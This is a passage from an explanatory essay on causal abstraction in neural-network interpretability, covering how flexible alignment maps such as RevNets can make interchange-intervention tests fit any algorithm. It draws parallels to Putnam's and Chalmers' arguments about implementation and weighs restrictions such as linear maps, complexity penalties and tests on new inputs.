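4. Consider a swap. The variable's new coordinate identifies the source and the leftover coordinate identifies the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer. Unless the source and the base are the same input, no input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ is still undefined there.
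5. Define φ⁻¹ for this combination by choosing an unused activation from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption at least one activation gives that answer. Since the answer ranks strictly first and the network is continuous, all activations close enough to it give the same answer. There are uncountably many of these and only countably many combinations, so each combination can have its own.
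6. Pair off the remaining activations and coordinates in any way, so that φ is invertible everywhere.

If the variables lie in several layers, the proof repeats these steps one layer at a time. The swaps leave the leftover coordinates unchanged, so these coordinates still encode the base input and any swaps in earlier layers. The second assumption ensures that the next layer preserves this information, so the activations φ assigns in that layer can depend on it.

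The proof doesn't require φ to be continuous or simple. Two nearly identical activations may receive completely different coordinates, and φ⁻¹ may send neighbouring combinations of coordinates to activations that are far apart. Building such a map would require knowing everything about both the network and the algorithm in advance.

### Four inputs and sixteen swaps

A network with four possible inputs can illustrate the construction. It receives two bits, stores them as h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and outputs 1 if |h₁ − h₂| > 0.5, so it computes XOR. We can number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 0 to 3, and let φ map the activation for input n to the pair (n, n).

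The first coordinate will represent the algorithm's variable. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives the pair (n_s, n_b), where n_s is the number of the source and n_b the number of the base. In four of the 16 possible swaps, the source is the base, so nothing changes. The other 12 give pairs that no input produces, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ maps them to. Activations such as (5, 5) and (6, 6) make the network output 0, while (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0) make it output 1.

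Two different algorithms can compute XOR. The first has the variable V = x₁ and outputs V XOR x₂. The second has the variable W = x₁ OR x₂ and outputs 1 if W is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. Each algorithm has its own version of φ⁻¹.

| Base | Source | Pair after the swap | First algorithm's answer | Activation chosen | Second algorithm's answer | Activation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
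| 01 | 10 | (2, 1) | 0 | (5, 5) | 1 | (5, 0) |
| 00 | 01 | (1, 0) | 0 | (6, 6) | 1 | (6, 0) |
| 01 | 00 | (0, 1) | 1 | (5, 0) | 0 | (5, 5) |
| 10 | 11 | (3, 2) | 1 | (6, 0) | 1 | (7, 0) |
| 01 | 01 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1), unchanged | 1 | (0, 1), unchanged |

If we fill in the remaining swaps in the same way, both algorithms have an IIA of 100%, although they give different outputs for seven of the 16 swaps. Any other intermediate variable would also reach 100%, even a pointless one such as "the input is 01".

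The first algorithm describes this network well, since a researcher could swap h₁ itself, without any φ, and get the right answer every time. No unit holds W, yet both algorithms get the same perfect score because in each case φ stores the answers to the 12 new swaps like a lookup table. The network provides only a separate activation for each input and activations that lead to each answer.

The table grows quickly, and with 1,000 inputs and one variable, φ has to store 999,000 answers. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, so they ran experiments to see how much of the problem occurs in practice.

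### Three kinds of map on the equality task

They compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so the researchers searched for the best group of neurons by adding one at a time. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet). Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

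a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small ordinary networks. The layer can be undone exactly, whatever F and G are, by computing b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more complex.

The first task was hierarchical equality. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units each and answered over 99% of inputs correctly. The researchers trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm that computes the two equalities and for the one that computes only the first. Geiger and colleagues had seen the same pattern with DAS. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Whether the last layer seems to lose variables that the early layers hold therefore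 depends on the choice of map.

The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. They did so on new swaps, so they had not merely memorised the training examples. A random network still produces different activations for different inputs, and a flexible enough φ can itself compute much of the answer from those activations. As the networks learned the task, simpler maps gradually reached similar scores.

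For one algorithm, whose only variable is a copy of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with all three maps. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues investigated which part of the argument had failed. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through the network and found no two with the same activations. Nine repetitions with different random seeds gave the same result. The network had therefore not lost the information that the algorithm needs.

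The RevNet seems to have been the limiting factor. When they trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it reached an IIA of over 99% on those swaps. With the full training set, it could not exceed 55% even on the examples it was trained on. A likely reason is that the network gives inputs similar activations if they agree on both equalities. In the third layer, the smallest distance they found between the activations of any two inputs was about 0.0003. For inputs that differed in at least one equality, the smallest distance was 0.015, some 45 times as large. Among the inputs themselves, the corresponding distances differed only by a factor of about two. To move the first object from one run to another, φ has to separate activations that are almost the same.

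This makes a low score harder to interpret. Geiger and colleagues, using linear maps, could take the same algorithm's failure as reassurance that DAS does not fit everything. If the maps are non-linear, the failure may only mean that the researcher needs a larger RevNet or more training.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

In the equality experiments, nobody knew for certain which algorithm the network had learned. Sutter and colleagues removed this uncertainty with a second task, in which a network receives six objects and has to compute

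(P AND Q) OR (Q AND R),

where P, Q and R state whether the first, second and third pairs of objects match. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes the two brackets and combines them. Another, And-Or, uses the equivalent formula Q AND (P OR R), so its variables are Q and "P OR R". They trained one network to follow And-Or-And and another to follow And-Or, using interchange intervention training to place the variables in chosen neurons of the second layer. They then froze each network and tested both algorithms on it.

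| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Second-layer IIA, identity or linear map | Second-layer IIA, RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 0.75 | nearly the same as for And-Or-And |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

The simple maps identified the right algorithm both times, but the RevNet did not distinguish the two. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the paper that the theorem describes a practical problem, because the networks solve the task almost perfectly, their real algorithm is known, and the wrong algorithm still passes on swaps not used to train the map. The result is weaker evidence for simple maps in general, because the training method had put each variable in its own group of neurons, as the identity map assumes. A network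 trained in the ordinary way might not store its variables this way.

### Indirect objects in Pythia

The next experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They were tested on a version of the IOI task, in which the model has to choose between two names. In one prompt, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct answer is "Juana".

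The proposed algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records the order of the names. The algorithm answers with the second name if the giver is the person mentioned first (the ABAB pattern), and with the first name if the giver is the person mentioned second (ABBA). Swapping the variable from an ABAB prompt into the Juana prompt should change the answer to "Kristi". The researchers swapped half the coordinates in the middle layer and trained each map for two passes over a million swaps.

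Only the two larger models learn the task, but the RevNet fitted the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of all four sizes. It also fitted the algorithm to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though with a lower IIA than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that IIA falls because the activations of small language models come to point in similar directions late in training, a known problem that would make it harder for φ to extract the necessary information.

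They also followed the largest model through its training, and compared maps of different complexity.

| Map | Fit to the 410-million-parameter model during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect at every stage, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Much the same, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Linear | Rises roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, and is nearly perfect only at the end |

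The model starts to master the task at around step 3,000, so the eight-layer map could be fitted to the algorithm long before the model could do the task. The dip at step 1,000 may come from a phase in which the model predicts words mainly by how common they are. If it largely ignores the context, its activations are a poor source of information about the order of the names.

Linear maps behaved more as one would hope, because their score depended on whether the model had learned the task. But their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that a linear map can also partly "learn the task" instead of finding how the model does it.

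The results also depended on how well the map was trained. For the untrained model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then suddenly dropped. Someone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm doesn't fit. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model with different random seeds, they found no good match in one version, even though it had learned the task. They suspect they had not tuned the map's training well enough, since they could not run an extensive search for better settings.

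### How a network that fails the task can pass the test

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not explain these fits to untrained and incapable models. An algorithm that always gives the right answer can't be an exact abstraction of a network that often gives the wrong one. The fits still reached 100% IIA because IIA mostly measures something other than exact abstraction.

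The small XOR network shows why. Suppose we reverse its output rule, so that it outputs 1 if |h₁ − h₂| is at most 0.5 and gets all four inputs wrong. The network still has a separate activation for each input and can produce both outputs. We can therefore choose activations for the 12 new pairs as before, with the two kinds exchanged, and all 12 swaps succeed. The only swaps that fail are the four in which the source and base are the same input, since they return the network's own wrong output. The IIA is 75%, although the network's accuracy is zero.

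With many inputs, the network's wrong answers barely lower the score. If a network has n inputs and the researcher tests all pairs, the source is the same as the base in 1/n of them. A map of this kind can therefore reach an IIA of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 99.9% for 1,000 inputs, even if the network answers none of them correctly. The fifth assumption is thus essential for an exact abstraction but hardly affects IIA, the number researchers usually report.

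This is another reason to compare IIA with task accuracy. If a model is correct only half the time but IIA is 100%, the map must have supplied at least some of the answers. The comparison doesn't help with a network that solves its task, such as the ones trained on And-Or-And and And-Or, because its accuracy is also close to 100%.

### Names that the map has not seen

In the main IOI experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names in each set. For the randomly initialised model, even complex maps no longer found a match. For the fully trained model, the RevNet still fitted perfectly, and the linear map had a reasonably high IIA.

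In their discussion section, Sutter and colleagues write that the learned map fails to generalise when the names in the two sets differ, but they do not mention that this happened only in the random model. The details in their appendix are more favourable to causal abstraction. In a random network, nothing connects the activations for one name with those for another, so a map trained on some names has no basis for handling the rest. A map can carry over to new names in a trained model that represents the order of the names in the same way whoever the people are. Similarly, the rotations that Boundless DAS learned in Alpaca had worked under new conditions, while those it learned in a random model had not.

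Testing on new names is therefore a good way to tell whether the fit comes from the model or from the map, but a weaker way to tell which algorithm the model uses. Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on the IOI task, so it is unknown whether a false algorithm would also have fit the trained model on new names. On the task with six objects, the false algorithm did fit on new inputs, but those came from the same distribution as the training inputs.

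### The non-linear representation dilemma

Every choice of alignment map assumes something about how networks encode information. Swapping groups of neurons assumes that neurons are the natural units, a view called the privileged bases hypothesis. Rotations assume the linear representation hypothesis. RevNets allow for arbitrary non-linear encodings.

A researcher who permits only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, while one who permits all maps can fit any algorithm to the network. Between these extremes, more complex maps give higher accuracy, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough to explain a network without an assumption about how the network encodes variables.

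Researchers had already debated how complex a probe should be. A complex probe may memorise the relation between activations and labels, while a simple one may overlook information that is there. They proposed several remedies, including Hewitt and Liang's random labels and measures that reward simple probes, but never agreed on one. Interventions were supposed to settle the debate, but an unrestricted φ raises the same problem, because the map used for the intervention can do the computing itself, as a complex probe could.

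The experiments also cannot easily show which assumption is right, because a method that presupposes linear encoding is not a neutral test of whether the encoding is linear. In the largest Pythia model, results with the linear map followed the model's progress and results with the RevNet did not, which may suggest that the model encodes the order of names linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say that they cannot justify it formally.

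Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to expect the variables to be linearly encoded can restrict φ to linear maps. Otherwise, they have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests that the problem does not arise for linear maps, but the later work on parasite features showed that this was too optimistic. That work places rotations and more general linear maps on the same scale of flexibility, where more flexible maps make it easier to find a false pathway.

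How often researchers face the dilemma depends on how often language models encode variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that nobody had found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a large pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have them. They also point to a similar dispute in neuroscience, where researchers commonly use linear maps to relate brain activity to computational models. Some neuroscientists consider these maps too permissive, and others too strict.

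## Which restrictions would make the claim informative again

Philosophers of mind faced a version of this problem decades before interpretability researchers did. Many of them held that a system has a mind because of the computation it carries out, so they needed a rule for deciding which computations a physical system performs. If the rule counts every system as performing every computation, the theory can't distinguish systems that have minds from systems that don't.

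### Rocks, walls and automata

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. Such an automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof and then replies to it. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07.

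1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Call the ranges of states it passes through in the seven minutes s₁ to s₇.
2. Define state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
3. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence ABABABA.

Putnam assumed little more than that the rock never repeats a state and that we may group its states however we like. This free grouping plays the same role as the unrestricted alignment map in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

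In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle gave the example of a wall that implements the word processor Wordstar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition, which required causal relations among the program's states, could probably rule the wall out. But a causal requirement doesn't answer his deeper objection that no physical fact makes something a 0 or a 1, since an observer has to assign those roles.

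Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only one history of the rock. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move from a to b whenever it was in a, even if the weather had been different. It would also need states that match those the automaton never entered between 12:00 and 12:07, and these would have to follow one another correctly too. Causal abstraction similarly requires the network and the algorithm to agree after interventions.

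However, Chalmers then found that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock that reliably runs through a sequence of states and a dial that stays where it is set. Each dial setting gives a separate sequence, so we can assign any of the automaton's states that the first sequence missed to another setting. Such a system implements every automaton that takes no input. For automata with inputs, Chalmers added a memory that records every input. The system then implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as the system. For example, a device that always outputs 0, together with a dial and a record of its inputs, implements a machine that tests whether each input number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

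The 2025 theorem has similar conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations, so the activations record the input, and the network must give the right answers. In both cases, anyone who can translate that record without restriction can find whatever intermediate variable they want in it.

Chalmers proposed describing a computation as a list of components that affect one another, and requiring a separate physical region for each. The system must behave correctly for every combination of component states. This rules out most lookup tables, because they have no entries for combinations of component states from different histories. The only false implementations Chalmers could still construct were systems in which every component stores a copy of all the others at every step. With three components, such a system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would have to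 be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger, which is physically impossible.

The map in the theorem's proof avoids this growth because an exact real number can hold unlimited information, so one coordinate can identify the whole input. In a real network with 16-bit numbers, a coordinate can distinguish at most 65,536 inputs, so the map would need several coordinates per variable for a larger set. Alignment maps also drop the requirement of separate regions. Chalmers had warned that without some such independence, a computation with many components would be no harder to implement than one without them. But requiring separate regions seemed too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves its variables from place to place. Chalmers left open how much looser the condition could be.

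Requiring causal structure did not settle the matter because it constrains a system only after someone has decided what its parts are. Trained networks spread their variables over many neurons, so researchers have to choose the parts, and that choice brings back much of the freedom Putnam's argument relied on. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argued against Chalmers on different grounds, defending the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system implements an automaton's trace, the sequence of states in one run. Bishop's argument matters less for neural networks, because researchers can intervene on them and see what would have happened.

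### Implementation without explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger version of these triviality arguments, and they accept its conclusion. They deny that it makes computational explanation trivial:

1. A causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, so that we can answer what-if questions about it and, in principle, control it.
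2. If an algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of a network, it meets this standard. Every what-if question about the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network, and researchers can change one variable without disturbing the others.
3. This is true however strange the translation is, so a strange translation is no reason to deny that the network implements the algorithm.
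4. But researchers hardly ever want to understand one fixed set of responses from one network at one time. They see a small sample of its behaviour, they may want to know what further training would do, and the task itself is usually open-ended.
5. A good explanation should therefore predict what the network will do in new circumstances.
6. It can do so only if the network handles new inputs through the same variables.
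7. Which translations to permit therefore depends on how the system works and learns, and may differ between brains and networks or between tasks.

Their example is a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of smiling or frowning faces. If the child judges whether the two items in each pair are the same and then compares the judgements, we would expect the child to still succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. If the child can tell the arrows apart but still fails, the variable B₂ did not represent sameness in general.

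Geiger and colleagues also see a use for the theorem, because its proof gives a method for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm that solves the task. They add that the method may not be practical, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the necessary maps. This overstates the difficulty, since it was true of only one of the three equality algorithms, and Sutter and colleagues fitted the other two almost perfectly.

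The argument protects the definition of implementation, since someone who never took implementation to be explanatory loses little when it becomes easy to achieve. It helps less when a researcher has to choose a map. The sixth step relies on variables "native to how the system works", but Sutter and colleagues said a researcher has to assume how a network encodes its variables. The dilemma therefore returns as a question about which maps will predict well. That is still progress, because predictions can fail, whereas nobody has found a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

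Correct outputs on new inputs cannot show which algorithm a network uses, though, because different algorithms can give the same answer to every input, as do And-Or-And and And-Or, the two that Sutter and colleagues tested on six objects. A network's mistakes are more informative. Suppose all three pairs match, so every intermediate variable should be true, but an unfamiliar kind of object makes one variable false. A network that computes "P AND Q" and "Q AND R" still gives the right answer, because it needs only one of them to be true, while a network that computes Q and "P OR R" gives the wrong answer, because it needs both. Researchers can use such mistakes only if their map still reads the variables correctly for the unfamiliar objects.

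Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues as evidence that locating variables helps with prediction. The located variables helped predict the model's behaviour on task variants where other prediction methods can fail. In the price comparison task, for instance, the amounts might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The currency makes no difference to the comparison, but a model could fail to treat the unfamiliar version as the same task. Roughly, the model was right when it applied the algorithm it already used to the new input. This work used only linear maps, so it supports the view that linear maps can be predictive but does not show that flexible maps would do worse. A direct test would fit a rotation and a RevNet to the same variable and compare their predictions on the same new inputs.

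A similar question arises about what a network represents. Following Harding, Geiger and colleagues hold that part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. If implementation is enough for representation, unrestricted maps give every capable network an enormous number of representations. Geiger and colleagues therefore think it sensible to tie representation to generalisation too, at least for researchers who want to predict unseen behaviour.

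### Linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only rotations and other linear maps. One reason to favour these maps is that a layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, so later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists give a similar reason. The restriction excludes the lookup table in the theorem's proof, and in the experiment with six objects it distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one.

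Linear maps will miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, and it can be hard to tell when this has happened. In the Othello model, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) found a non-linear representation of the board, although the model linearly encodes whether a piece is "mine" or "yours". A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true, and no linear function of these two variables computes this. The same activations can therefore look linear or non-linear depending on which variable is chosen.

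A change of variable does not always help. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences. The networks stored them in what the researchers called "onion" representations. The direction of a vector gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the position. In a simplified version, let the first symbol have size 1 and the second size 0.1, with one coordinate for the symbol a and one for b:

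| Sequence | Coordinate for a | Coordinate for b |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 0.1 |
| b, a | 0.1 | 1 |
| b, b | 0 | 1.1 |
| a, a | 1.1 | 0 |

No linear map can isolate the second symbol here. When the base is "a, b" and the source is "b, b", the second symbol is the same, so the swap must change nothing. The difference between these two states is (−1, 1), so the map must discard that direction. When the source is "b, a", the swap should produce "a, a". But the difference is now (−0.9, 0.9), which lies in the same direction, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "a, b".

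Circles and helices are a milder problem, because a rotation can still isolate them if the researcher allows a subspace of two or three dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues as strong evidence of non-linear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of linear features with several dimensions. This difference in classification partly explains why Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model while others saw growing evidence of non-linear encoding.

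Recent theory suggests that linearity is a matter of degree. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study networks that see squares and circles in red or blue. They subtract the average activation for red circles from that for red squares, do the same for the blue shapes, and measure the cosine similarity α of the two directions. If α is 1, the network encodes shape along the same direction whatever the colour. For a simple linear network, they prove that training ends with

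α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

For the inputs, ν_x is the strength of the variation that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the variation that depends on shape alone. ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. α ends at 0.6 if both ratios are 0.25, and reaches 1 if either is zero. This helps explain why networks trained on clean category labels often have consistent directions, and why others do not.

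Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, the nonlinear step in a layer weakens the alignment, and they found evidence of this in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. A researcher may therefore find a cleaner direction just before a nonlinearity than just after it. Their measure describes how activations are arranged, not which directions the network uses, so it can support the choice of a linear map but is not evidence for the match found with that map.

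### Penalising complicated maps

A researcher could allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. Sutter and colleagues point to several attempts to do this for probes. Hewitt and Liang used random labels to control for a probe's ability to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) explicitly measured the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) scored probes by description length.

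Description length is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels if they already have the activations. In a simple version, we first send the probe and then correct its mistakes. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels directly could take 1,000 bits. A probe that takes 100 bits to describe and gets 98% of them right needs about another 141 bits for corrections, or 241 in total. A perfect probe needs no corrections, but if it takes 900 bits to describe, it is worse by this measure.

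The complexity of an alignment map also depends on how we measure it. A RevNet would have to be large to reproduce the long lookup table in the theorem's proof. But if the network is given and the algorithm is short, as proposed algorithms usually are, a short program could generate every entry. It would run the network to find which inputs the coordinates identify, then run the algorithm to get the answer. So a penalty on RevNet size would exclude this map, but a penalty on program length would hardly discourage it.

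Reporting accuracy at several levels of map complexity avoids choosing a single trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the largest Pythia model, the deepest RevNet's score was almost uninformative, but the simplest map that fitted well changed a great deal during training. This comparison shows that training made the information easier to use, but it does not show that the model uses the proposed algorithm.

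Another restriction would limit how much a map can stretch activations. Sun and Toneva define a network's representations through linear maps between each layer and the outputs, and require that these maps never lengthen a vector. Applying the same requirement to an invertible alignment map and its inverse would leave only rotations and reflections. This would rule out the map that linked gender to verb number through z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g, which stretches some activations by about 62%. The restriction makes parasite features harder to build but doesn't eliminate them, because one was also found in GPT-2 medium using rotations.

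### Testing on new inputs

A map that has only memorised the swaps in its training data will fail on new ones, so researchers should at least test it on inputs kept out of training. This test rules out more maps when the new inputs differ more from the training inputs. In the indirect object task, a map fitted to a random Pythia model still worked on new sentences but failed on new names.

Many false matches also work on new inputs, including the map that made Llama "carry the seven" and the RevNet that fitted the wrong algorithm to six objects. But the new inputs came from the same source as the training inputs, so the maps could rely on the same regularities. Geiger and colleagues use a stricter test, replacing faces with arrows or dollars with lira. Such changes could break the false matches, though nobody has yet shown that they would.

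A failure on new inputs can have an innocent explanation. Yang and colleagues estimate how often a direction learned from red shapes misclassifies blue ones as

error ≈ Φ(−α · d/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ is the spread of the blue activations along the learned direction. If d/(2σ) is 2, the error is about 2% when α is 1 and about 12% when α is 0.6. The network could encode shape for both colours and still give a poor result. It could also use a variable only for familiar inputs, in which case the match is correct but covers a narrower range. The researcher then has to limit the claim, and the test has shown where the limit lies.

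### Random networks and false algorithms as controls

Fitting the same map to an untrained network shows how much of the score depends on training. This control reveals that the perfect RevNet scores in Pythia don't depend on training, and it also detects fits that rely on a very wide layer.

Comparison with a random network is a much weaker control when the question is which algorithm a trained network uses. A false algorithm may fit because training has created convenient directions that a random network lacks. For example, a random network probably has no direction that reliably controls whether a verb is singular or plural, so a false algorithm that relies on such a direction in the trained network would easily beat the random baseline.

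Keeping the network and changing the algorithm is more informative, and closer to what Hewitt and Liang did when they kept the activations and randomised the labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, Arora and colleagues (2024) had already applied this kind of control to causal abstraction. "Carry the seven" is a particularly clear example. But the controls must be about as hard to fit as the serious algorithm, because a control that is too complicated will fail for that reason alone and make the serious algorithm look better than it should.

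### Natural activations only

A researcher could also accept only swaps that produce an activation some ordinary input produces. This would exclude the map in the theorem's proof, because that map sends every real swap to an activation that no input produces.

The four-input XOR network shows how strong this rule is. Swapping h₁ always gives a state that another input produces, so the algorithm with V = x₁ passes. The other algorithm, with W = x₁ OR x₂, can't pass under any map. Swaps stay among the four natural activations only if those activations form a complete grid in the new coordinates. In a two-by-two grid, the input 00 shares its first coordinate with another input. Swapping that input's first coordinate into 00 changes nothing, but the algorithm predicts an answer of 1. In a grid with a single row or column, swaps replace either everything or nothing, which also contradicts the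 algorithm.

The rule is too strict for most networks. Even the correct swap in the copying network breaks it. In a language model, almost no partial swap produces an activation that exactly matches the one some text would produce. Researchers therefore have to accept activations that are close enough to natural ones.

If the map is otherwise unrestricted, allowing activations to differ even slightly from natural ones makes the false algorithm fit again. Earlier, we sent the 12 new swaps in the XOR network to distant activations such as (5, 0) and (6, 6). We could have used activations such as (1.001, 0) and (0.001, 0), which give the same answers and lie within 0.01 of natural activations. The same is true of any network with continuous layers, as long as one layer holds all the variables and some input produces each answer. Requiring closeness to natural activations therefore helps only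 when combined with a limit on how abruptly the map can change, such as linearity.

### What gets past all of them

The restrictions differ in what they exclude, and most can also reject a correct match.

| Restriction | False matches it excludes | False matches it lets through | Correct matches it can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps | Lookup tables | Parasite features | Onion representations |
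| Penalty on complexity | Large RevNets, if size is the measure | Parasite features; tables that a short program can generate | Complicated encodings that the network really uses |
| Success on new inputs | Memorised swaps | "Carry the seven" | Variables used only for familiar inputs |
| Higher score than a random network | Fits that need only distinct activations | False algorithms that exploit trained directions | Variables that a random network also happens to carry |
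| Exactly natural activations | The map in the theorem's proof | Swaps that imitate a different natural input | Most matches in real networks |
| Nearly natural activations | Swaps that move far from ordinary states | Lookup tables with small steps | Correct swaps that move further than false ones |

Combining restrictions helps. If a linear map works on new names in a trained model but fails in a randomly initialized one, it cannot be a lookup table. But a parasite feature, such as the one that links gender to verb number, can still pass all of these restrictions. It needs only a linear map, works on new sentences, and depends on a direction learned in training. Swapping it can also produce activations that exactly match those another input produces naturally.

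In their work on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues explain why restrictions on the map miss this case. A feature has an input side (the value it takes for each input) and an output side (its effect on the answer). A swap test checks whether the map connects the two sides during an intervention, not whether they are connected when the network runs normally. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient, even when the map is a rotation. A researcher therefore also has to study the network's normal runs.
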